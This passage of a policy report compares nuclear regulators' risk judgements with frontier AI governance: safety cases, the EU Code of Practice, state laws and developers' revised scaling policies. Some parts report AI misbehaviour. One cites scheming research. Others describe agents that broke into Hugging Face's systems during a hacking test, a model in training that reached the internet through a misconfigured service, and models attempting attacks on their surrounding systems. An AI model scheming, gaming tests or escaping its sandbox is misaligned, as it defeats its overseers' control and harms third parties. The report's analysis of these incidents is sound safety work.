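Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports a similar argument from the American regulator, the NRC, which thinks that its present standards leave too much to subjective judgement and so produce overly conservative assessments. The NRC proposes to stop using the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", the closest American equivalent of ALARP. It would keep the linear model because it found no adequate scientific support for a safe threshold. President Trump had ordered the NRC to reconsider both the phrase and the model, so this proposal also began with a government that wanted regulation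 to be less of an obstacle.

### Studies of American plants

If regulators keep demanding more, nuclear plants should become more expensive to build, and they have. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) investigated why by breaking the cost of American plants into components, using data from five decades. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase.

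This supports the campaigners' point that projects can be late and expensive for reasons that have little to do with inspectors. Regulators may still be partly responsible, because some of the additional supervision may exist to satisfy them. Rising costs also can't show that a requirement was excessive, since an expensive precaution may be worth having.

An Associated Press investigation of ageing American reactors, published in June 2011, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Fingleton's. The reporters found that the NRC had repeatedly weakened standards, or failed to enforce them, when old plants could no longer comply. When valves leaked, the NRC allowed more leakage, in some cases up to 20 times the original limit. When steam generator tubes cracked, the industry got an easier test for them.

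The NRC answered that the original limits had been deliberately cautious and that later research had shown it could relax them safely. The same argument supports raising the pressure cap on the hypothetical vessel in the introduction, and it may be true of some valves but not others. The reporters were looking for relaxations, so they did not compare them with the requirements that the NRC had added over the same decades, many of them after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This biased their selection in the opposite direction from the taskforce's.

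A plant can also lose safety margin through a series of changes that are each acceptable. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency was concerned that higher power output, longer plant lives and new fuel designs might together reduce margins in this way. In a 2007 report, an expert group working on the agency's Safety Margins Action Plan proposed measuring the combined effect. For each sequence of events that might damage the plant, engineers multiply its expected frequency by the probability that it would exceed a safety limit. They add up the results and compare the totals before and after a change.

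With invented figures for a reactor whose owner wants to increase its power, the calculation might look like this:

| Sequence | Frequency per year | Chance of exceeding the limit, before | Chance of exceeding the limit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Rare fault | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

Before the change, each sequence contributes 1 in 10 million a year, for a total of 2 in 10 million. Afterwards the total is 5 in 10 million, two and a half times as high, but an inspector who looked only at the rare fault would see the risk double. A later group tested the method on a hypothetical 10% increase in power at the Zion plant in Illinois. The test did not establish whether margins at working plants had shrunk over the years.

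Other researchers have used inspection records, which are far more plentiful than accidents but include only the violations that inspectors notice. Suppose that one plant commits 10 violations and its inspector finds 8 of them, while another commits 20 and its inspector finds 6. The second plant has the better record even though it broke the rules twice as often. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used NRC inspection data to estimate together how likely a plant was to break the rules and how likely an inspector was to notice. He found that inspectors differed considerably in how many violations they detected.

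That finding affects both sides of the argument about ratcheting. If a plant's recorded violations increase, its operator may have become careless, the NRC may be asking for more, or a new inspector may be better at finding violations. Feinstein's method can help separate the inspector's contribution from the plant's, but it can't show whether the rules were too strict or too lax.

In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) tested whether a stronger profit motive made plants less safe. When several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which kept more of the profit from running them. She compared changes in safety records at those reactors with changes at reactors that had not been sold. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation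 doses and serious enforcement actions.

She found no evidence that safety deteriorated after the sales, and for a given amount of electricity it improved. One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so an owner that wants more output also wants fewer faults. This is good evidence against the simple view that commercial owners cut corners, but it covers only problems that occur often enough to count. An owner that wants to avoid a shutdown next month doesn't necessarily worry about a hole that is slowly forming in a vessel head. Such a hole formed at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy wanted to keep the plant running.

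### Oil platforms and leaky houses

Norway regulates its offshore oil industry largely by setting goals, and its regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, relies heavily on dialogue and trust. In January 2019 the country's Auditor General published an investigation of the authority that examined its supervision of particular installations, including the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea. The auditors concluded that the authority's inspections often had too little effect on the companies. The authority sometimes accepted a company's word that it had corrected a fault, and it was slow to use stronger sanctions when problems persisted.

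The faults that inspectors had identified remained on the platforms, though nobody needed to lower a standard for that to happen. A researcher who compared Norway's written requirements over time might have seen them stay the same or become stricter. Installations like Goliat had attracted attention because of their troubles, so the investigation can't show how the authority performed across the whole industry.

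In New Zealand, standards slipped at thousands of building sites. The Building Act 1991 introduced a national performance-based code. A house had to keep out water that could cause damage, but the builder could choose how. Many builders in the 1990s used smooth plaster-like cladding with no cavity behind it, often on houses with little or no roof overhang. Some frames were made of untreated timber. Water got in through cracks and joints, could not drain away, and rotted the wood.

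PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, plausibly between 22,000 and 89,000, at a total cost of about NZ$11.3 billion. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2003) attributes the failure to a lack of accountability. Local councils and private certifiers were supposed to check that a new method would work, but the certifiers depended on builders for their business.

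This is the clearest evidence here that a goal-based regime can accept too little for years. It applies poorly to nuclear power in one respect, because an operator can't choose a competitor to ONR. But New Zealand also had the advantage, which nuclear regulators lack, that failures soon became obvious. Many houses began to rot within a few years, and parliament replaced the Act in 2004.

### Why the trend is hard to measure

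Nuclear accidents are too rare to provide that kind of warning. A country with 10 reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident every year, has a 99.8% chance of avoiding one over 20 years. If its regulator let margins erode until an accident was ten times as likely, the chance of avoiding one would still be 98%. Two decades without a severe accident would therefore be almost useless for deciding whether the regulator was too strict or too weak.

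The margins themselves would be better evidence, but regulators seldom publish them as a series, and a series may reveal little if the calculation method changes. EDF's damage tolerance level at Hunterston B, for example, rose largely because EDF changed the calculation.

ONR's current reforms may make such comparisons harder. The draft of its new handbook merges two of the nine numerical targets and leaves out the principles specific to graphite cores. Fyfe expects ONR's revised guidance to be 30% to 40% shorter. Shorter guidance may well be easier to use, but no one will be able to tell from its length whether inspectors are asking for less. Andy Mayall of the Environment Agency told the same Energy Security and Net Zero Committee hearing that risk aversion was "a very difficult thing to measure", and that his agency was still looking at how to measure it.

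People can also disagree about whether the regulator was strict or lenient in a single case. Lizzi Collinge, the MP whose constituency contains the Heysham reactors, told Fyfe that ONR was cautious "to the point of silliness" about cracked graphite. She objected to making operators show that the control rods alone could shut a reactor down in a 1-in-10,000-year earthquake, without counting the backup systems. Fyfe replied that ONR followed international good practice. Hunterston B had to meet the same test, and a critic of its restarts would point out that ONR let EDF double the permitted number of cracked bricks and then drop the limit. Both descriptions are accurate, because Collinge is comparing the demand with the risk as she sees it, while the critic is comparing it with what ONR demanded before.

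The cases that reach the public are also a poor sample. Companies told the taskforce about the ones that annoyed them, while investigators and journalists concentrated on those that had gone wrong or seemed as if they might. A fairer test would take a random sample of inspectors' requests, including those that operators accepted immediately, and record the estimated risk and cost of each. It would still miss the modules that operators never proposed because they assumed the regulator would refuse.

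## Who decides acceptable risk under rules for frontier AI

ONR inspectors judge a nuclear operator's safety case against the regulator's published targets. Developers of frontier AI mostly set their own criteria, although since August 2026 a European regulator has been able to penalise a developer whose argument it rejects.

### Safety cases and principles

Two papers from 2024 proposed goal-based ways of regulating frontier AI. Both came largely from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and they share three authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

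In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before a major decision such as releasing a model. Inside a company, one team would write the case, another would review it, and senior managers or the board would decide. A regulator could also ask for it. Under the mildest version of the proposal, the regulator would read the case to learn about the technology but couldn't block the release. Under a stricter version, the regulator would use the case to decide whether the developer had done enough, as ONR does with a reactor.

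A few developers had already published safety frameworks, company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions a model needs once it has them. A safety case must show that a model complies with the framework and explain why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough. The easiest argument is inability, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if someone tries to use it for one. Buhl and colleagues expected this argument to fail as models improved, and they thought nobody yet had well-established methods for supporting the alternatives, such as an argument that safeguards would contain a dangerous model.

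They preferred safety cases to detailed rules mainly because the technology changes quickly and developers know more about it than regulators do. A developer could use whatever tests suited its model, and would have a reason to invent better ones. But each case takes a lot of work to write and review, two reviewers may reach different conclusions, and outsiders may never see the document. Safety cases could make regulatory capture more or less likely. A reviewer with wide discretion can do a company favours, but lobbyists may find it easier to influence one set of rules than a series of technical reviews. Buhl and colleagues warned that using safety cases might be inadvisable unless developers improved their methods and regulators built the capacity to review the cases.

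A safety case also needs an objective. Buhl and colleagues gave an example in which a risk was unacceptable if the model had a 1 in 10 million chance or more each year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. ONR uses the same frequency as its basic safety objective for accidents that kill at least 100 people. Buhl and colleagues expected early AI safety cases to have vaguer objectives or to rely on capability thresholds. They noted that regulators typically set the objective, but that developers could choose it if reviewers assessed the choice. A company whose model is close to the limit may gain more from choosing the objective than from any argument that the model meets it.

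*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommended that lawmakers start with principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" and add specific rules as best practices emerged. Until then, regulators and independent third parties would watch developers closely, and governments would urgently build the expertise to do so. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. Their presence alone would not be enough. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspectors saw the boric acid but did not recognise what it might mean.

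Schuett and colleagues gave largely the usual reasons for goal-based regulation and acknowledged the usual drawback, that companies have less certainty. Principles also cost more to enforce and can leave gaps in accountability, while rules are easier to check but may contain loopholes. They assumed that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, but admitted that this doesn't clearly favour either approach, since an untrustworthy company can abuse both.

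Schuett and colleagues' recommendation also assumes that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Hunterston B supports this only in part. ONR needed outside specialists to judge EDF's safety case, but writing a better rule than the limit of 350 cracked bricks would probably have taken much of the same analysis. American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite order, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, starting with concrete rules and moving towards principles later. But the experts who wrote those rules already worked for the regulator.

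### What safety engineers objected to

Safety engineers have since questioned how much of the safety case method AI researchers have adopted. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and keep it up to date until the plant closes. Much of the AI literature instead concentrates on the decision to release a finished model, which the developer calls safe because its tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test them against bird strikes, but the argument for their safety rests on decisions engineers made throughout development.

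An AI safety case written at the end of development could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company has already decided. Haddon-Cave criticised the Nimrod safety cases for much the same reason.

Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which hazards count. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It would not cover a model that did psychological harm by flattering its users.

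Somebody must decide how much of the risk that remains after mitigation to accept. For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported reducing the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remaining risk. But if the figure applied to each task, a model that performed a million tasks could still scheme in almost 10,000 of them, and the percentage doesn't show whether that is tolerable.

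Feakins and colleagues think ALARP could help with such decisions. They recognise that if the harm from an existential catastrophe is effectively infinite, even a negligible probability produces an infinite risk. ALARP doesn't really remove this difficulty, because in a cost-benefit analysis of the kind ONR accepts, an infinite harm would justify any expense. Somebody would have to put a finite value on the harm or set the calculation aside.

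The complaint about timing has been partly addressed. Buhl and colleagues described updating a safety case throughout a system's life, and the EU's current code of practice requires developers to assess risk throughout that life. The shortage of standards is harder to fix. Car and nuclear engineers can derive many safety requirements from established standards, but AI developers have few such standards.

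Feakins and colleagues also object to turning safety case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should fit its context. Their objection conflicts with the plan to move from principles to rules. Relevant good practice in nuclear regulation is a compromise between the two.

### The EU's acceptance procedure

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are broadly risks of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to demonstrate compliance. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act. A developer that signs it agrees to take these steps:

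1. It writes a framework in which it must "describe and justify" how it will decide whether risks are acceptable. For each risk it normally defines tiers of model capability. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a range of probabilities, but it may also be a word such as "moderate" or "critical".
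3. It adds a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people manage to get round.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It may proceed only if the answer is yes. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess it again.
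5. It writes a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain "a detailed justification" for accepting the risk, details of the margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The developer makes every decision in this procedure. The Code lists what the safety margin must take into account but sets no minimum size. Engineers could measure the margin in bar for the pressure vessel in the introduction because they knew, at least roughly, the pressure at which it would burst. Nobody has located the equivalent point of failure for AI, but the developer still has to leave a margin below it.

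Other parts of the Code restrict the developer more. A developer's tests and risk estimates must be at least "state of the art", so a company with weaker methods than its rivals would be easy to criticise. Like relevant good practice, this standard could keep rising. The Code's demands can also fall, since a developer need not protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it means one company can remove another's obligation by publishing a model.

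The developer must settle its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office access to the framework within five business days of settling it. A developer new to the Code could therefore leave the Office about a week to read the developer's criteria before release.

### One model, two decisions

Suppose that two developers, Alder and Birch, have trained models with identical abilities. Both measure skill at cyberattacks with the same 100 simulated break-ins. All the figures are invented:

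| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins completed | 40 | 40 |
| Safety margin | 10 | 15 |
| Score including the margin | 50 | 55 |
| Tier at which the risk becomes unacceptable | 60 | 50 |
| Decision | Release | Do not release |

Alder's experts think criminals would gain little from a model that scored below 60. Birch's experts put the threshold at 50, because they expect criminals to keep trying after the model fails. Both companies have defined a measurable tier that the model has not reached in tests, and can give reasons for their margin. Each could plausibly claim to have followed the Code.

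Alder and Birch disagree about how a score in a simulation translates into real crime, and there is no established answer. Their different margins don't explain the disagreement, because both decisions would stay the same if they swapped margins. Alder would still release the model because 55 is below 60, and Birch would still hold it back because 50 reaches its tier.

Birch might add a filter that blocks most requests for help with attacks, then decide that the risk has become acceptable. Birch would again be judging its own safeguard. Meanwhile, Alder is selling its model, which gives Birch's managers a reason to wonder whether 50 was too cautious.

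The AI Office could ask Alder to defend its figure of 60, and might find the defence weak. But the Office cannot point to a published tier that Alder has exceeded, whereas an ONR inspector can point to a legal limit when a worker receives more than 20 mSv in a year.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Developers' obligations began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require safeguards. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

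The Office can therefore reject a developer's conclusion that a risk is acceptable, but it has no equivalent of ONR's formal consent before release. Article 93 of the Act allows it to require safeguards when its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The AI Office must therefore make its own case, whereas ONR can withhold consent at a hold point if it remains unconvinced. The Office could also fine a developer for assessing or mitigating risk inadequately, but in a dispute over the safety margin, it would have to show why an "appropriate" margin was too small.

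The AI Office prefers to begin by talking. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them "a first tool of choice". The Office held these dialogues in the year before its powers began and planned to continue or intensify them afterwards. It may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough. Hawkins's river officers worked in much the same way, but the AI Office has much less need to exaggerate its penalties than they did.

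In August 2026 the Commission sent AI companies requests for information about security. Nemko Digital pointed out that these were not public findings of wrongdoing. By early October the Office had apparently not publicly rejected any developer's risk acceptance criteria, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the dialogues are.

### California, New York and Britain

American state laws give officials fewer grounds to reject a developer's judgment of acceptable risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The Act covers "foreseeable and material" risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't specify how likely such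 an incident may be before a developer has to hold back its model.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. No official can reject a threshold merely because it is too high. A company that promises less in its framework may therefore face less legal risk than one with a strict framework.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court might then have had to decide what was unreasonable, much as the Court of Appeal did in *Edwards*. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amended law replaced the ban with a framework requirement close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties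 of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Britain has no equivalent law for frontier AI. The government said in 2024 that it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not done so. Its AI Security Institute tests models in cooperation with developers but cannot stop a release.

| | Who writes the threshold | Who can reject it | What officials can enforce |
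|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developer | AI Office, mostly after release | Duties to assess and mitigate risk, through fines, required safeguards or withdrawal |
| California | Developer | Nobody before release | Publication, incident reporting and the developer's own framework |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer | Nobody before release | Similar duties, with higher penalties for repeat violations |
| Britain | Developer | Nobody | No duties specific to frontier AI |

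### How the bargaining differs from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, that people disagree about its risks, and that its development is fast and uncertain. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is itself useful. Most of these differences leave an AI regulator with less to rely on than a nuclear regulator when deciding what risk is acceptable.

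Nuclear operators and ONR agree on a unit, radiation dose, and on how to convert it into a risk of death. AI developers can also count deaths or dollars, but they have no accepted way to estimate either from a test score.

Severe reactor accidents are very rare, but nuclear engineers can estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and can inspect parts as they age. At Hunterston B, EDF could look at Reactor 3 to see what Reactor 4's core would soon be like. An AI model is a much poorer guide to its successor, which may have new abilities. AI developers have the advantage of being able to repeat a test thousands of times, but Buhl and colleagues warn that a model may change its behaviour to pass.

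Nuclear bargaining also has an upper limit, because an operator cannot exceed the legal dose limit for its workers, whatever compliance costs. The EU Code and the state laws set no comparable limit, although researchers have proposed numerical ones. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, which is a sensible way to make companies plan ahead. But the top tier is not a limit, because a developer whose model reaches it has to define a higher one.

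ONR's inspectors include specialists in graphite and civil engineering. The EU's AI Office has regulatory powers but too few specialists, and it is still recruiting. In a 2025 statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code said the Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. They cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example, because it had hired experts from leading developers although it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which found the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

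The number of companies gives the AI Office one advantage over ONR. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to manage systemic risk under the Act, few enough to supervise closely but enough for the Office to compare their frameworks and ask why one company's threshold is higher than another's. In Britain, EDF runs all the working reactors. Separate firms also find it harder to resist a regulator together in Scholz's model. But a concession to one developer gives its competitors an argument for the same treatment.

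The number of models the Office oversees may also rise. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass this threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or exempts some of them, the Office will have less time for each model.

The regulator's power to withhold consent probably affects the bargaining most. In the delay model above, the builder buys the £20 million pump because ONR can keep its new reactor shut. A developer racing to release a model before its competitors would have a similar reason to give way if a regulator could hold up the release until satisfied, but none of these AI rules grants that power. Once the model is on sale, the developer is more like the operator of a running plant, who can keep earning money while arguing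 with the regulator.

The AI Office can discourage a company from continuing to argue by threatening a fine or seeking the model's withdrawal. As with ONR and the pump, the threat works only if the company believes it. Even a successful withdrawal order would achieve little once people have downloaded the model, because the developer could stop distributing it but could not retrieve the copies.

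## How AI developers have changed their own risk limits

AI developers write most of their own risk limits and can usually change them with only the approval of their own managers and board, whereas an operator that wants to relax a limit in its safety case has to persuade ONR. The changes developers have made show how commitments hold up under close competition, but they are only indirect evidence of how a developer would negotiate with a regulator.

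### Anthropic's first revisions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy named dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and tied them to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer.

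The first edition also set a numerical safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the number with informal estimates of how much further progress might add to a model's abilities. It did so because testing was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer.

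Nobody can tell from this record whether the real margin shrank, because Anthropic could not measure it reliably before or after the change. But the revision removed a figure an outsider could have used to show the company had broken its own rule.

Anthropic also extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval made its teams test often instead of thoroughly. The change looks justified, since a year's experience prompted it, although only Anthropic could judge that experience.

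In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, which covers theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from the threats ASL-3 must protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Later that month Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

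Anthropic argued that people planning a weapon were more likely to get around a model's refusals than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it. Both points may be correct, but the changelog cites no new evidence for either. Judging by the published record, the change eroded the safety margin just before Anthropic had to meet the standard.

### The commitment to pause

Under the 2025 edition, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had no such measures, it had to withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It also promised to pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

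Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead has gone |
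| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay until Anthropic reduces risk at least as well as they do |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Pause training, but Anthropic might lower the requirement if the competitor's conduct seriously endangered the world | No promise to delay |

When several companies are racing, at least one close competitor may well have weak safeguards. Even a competitor's secrecy could free Anthropic from its promise, because Anthropic commits to matching its competitors' standard only if it has strong evidence about all of them. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It also plans to keep its ASL-3 protections against the simpler chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do.

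In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) added in its announcement of the change that governments had been slow to act and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that future models might need. Anthropic also found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high.

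Anthropic says it could have defined the safeguards for future models to be easy to achieve, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. Openly dropping a promise is better than keeping it in name only, though neither makes a model safer.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some have concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic can reply that its board always had the power to revise the policy and that a footnote in the 2025 edition warned it might lower its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. But a promise to pause matters most when a competitor is close, since a company with a long lead loses little by waiting.

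Anthropic claimed that the world might be less safe if it paused alone, and acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It did not claim to have found that weaker safeguards would be safe enough, so the change to its written commitment is margin erosion even if Anthropic is right about its competitors. It is much harder to establish whether any particular model has been less safe as a result.

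Version 3.0 tightened the disclosure rules. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the policy, must explicitly approve it. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review. These steps should make a bad decision easier to notice, but they don't specify how much risk is acceptable.

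### When another company takes the risk first

OpenAI added a clause about competitors ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in fields such as cybersecurity. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

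- rigorously confirms that this has happened
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. In one respect the clause is stricter than Anthropic's footnote, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the careless competitor. But Anthropic did promise to press the US government to regulate the risk. The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer, stating that the company's adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

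These clauses are based on marginal risk, the amount one company adds to a danger that already exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer's model creates a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. Five other developers then relax their safeguards, and each adds 0.2 percentage points. Each can say its contribution is only a tenth of the existing risk, but together they raise the total from 2% to 3%.

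The developers could answer that the total would rise by less, because criminals who already have the careless company's model gain little from five more models. That may be true if the models have the same abilities, but it is less convincing if one of the five is better at attacks, or if its safeguards would have stopped criminals whom the careless company had banned.

ONR doesn't accept this kind of argument from reactor operators, who can't justify the lack of a backup pump by showing that another reactor is more dangerous.

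OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its main safety statements of August and September 2026, so there is no sign yet that it has reduced a margin this way. But its internal safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the four conditions don't apply to those decisions. A competitor's poor safeguards could therefore influence a release without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it, and outsiders would have no way to know.

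The same edition removed persuasion from the main dangers OpenAI tests its models for. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It said it would instead deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations. The change narrowed the framework without new evidence that persuasive models were harmless, but it is unclear whether users ended up with less protection.

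### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then found that its next model, Astra, might be far better at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that by 7 August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

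OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new precautions, including stronger barriers between its test systems and the internet. OpenAI had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but it began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It estimated that this added about 20% to the computing cost of running those models.

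On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

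The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In practice, it paused parts of Astra's development and continued others under stricter controls. On 18 August, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. It then announced on a single day that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient.

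This probably didn't violate the rule as written, since OpenAI had specified the safeguards by the time it decided that the rule applied. But OpenAI chose when to make that decision, whereas an operator at one of ONR's hold points can't decide for itself when the hold begins and ends.

Some of the evidence for the safeguards is encouraging. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also uses filters outside the model, so many of the harmful requests that Astra didn't refuse might still fail. The new precautions are stricter, but OpenAI didn't say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so outsiders can't judge whether the margin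 was large enough for a model as capable as Astra.

A second incident followed on 20 September, when a model in training used a badly configured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The article also reports that OpenAI is using safety cases, which require stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. OpenAI expects this to slow its releases but increase its confidence that it can proceed safely.

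These decisions are the best evidence that competition does not always weaken a developer's limits. Of the three questions applied to the nuclear cases, the one about whether delay was profitable clearly favours OpenAI, because waiting postponed its income, whereas the operator of Davis-Besse earned money while it waited. New evidence also came before each pause. Independent checking was weaker, since OpenAI itself decided when its new requirements allowed the large training run to restart.

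The delays don't show that a company would have kept to its written limit without an incident. OpenAI might have paused even without a written limit, because a company whose agents have just broken into another firm's computers has to worry about its security, its reputation and possible lawsuits.

### Were the first thresholds only guesses?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, made a broader objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They argued that older safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power, have established risk thresholds that society broadly accepts, whereas AI companies have taken it upon themselves to decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision that calls for democratic debate. In their view, the companies replaced established safety methods with poorly defined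 alternatives and used talk of an arms race to justify accepting more risk. They were mainly concerned with military uses of AI, where a weak threshold could directly cause deaths.

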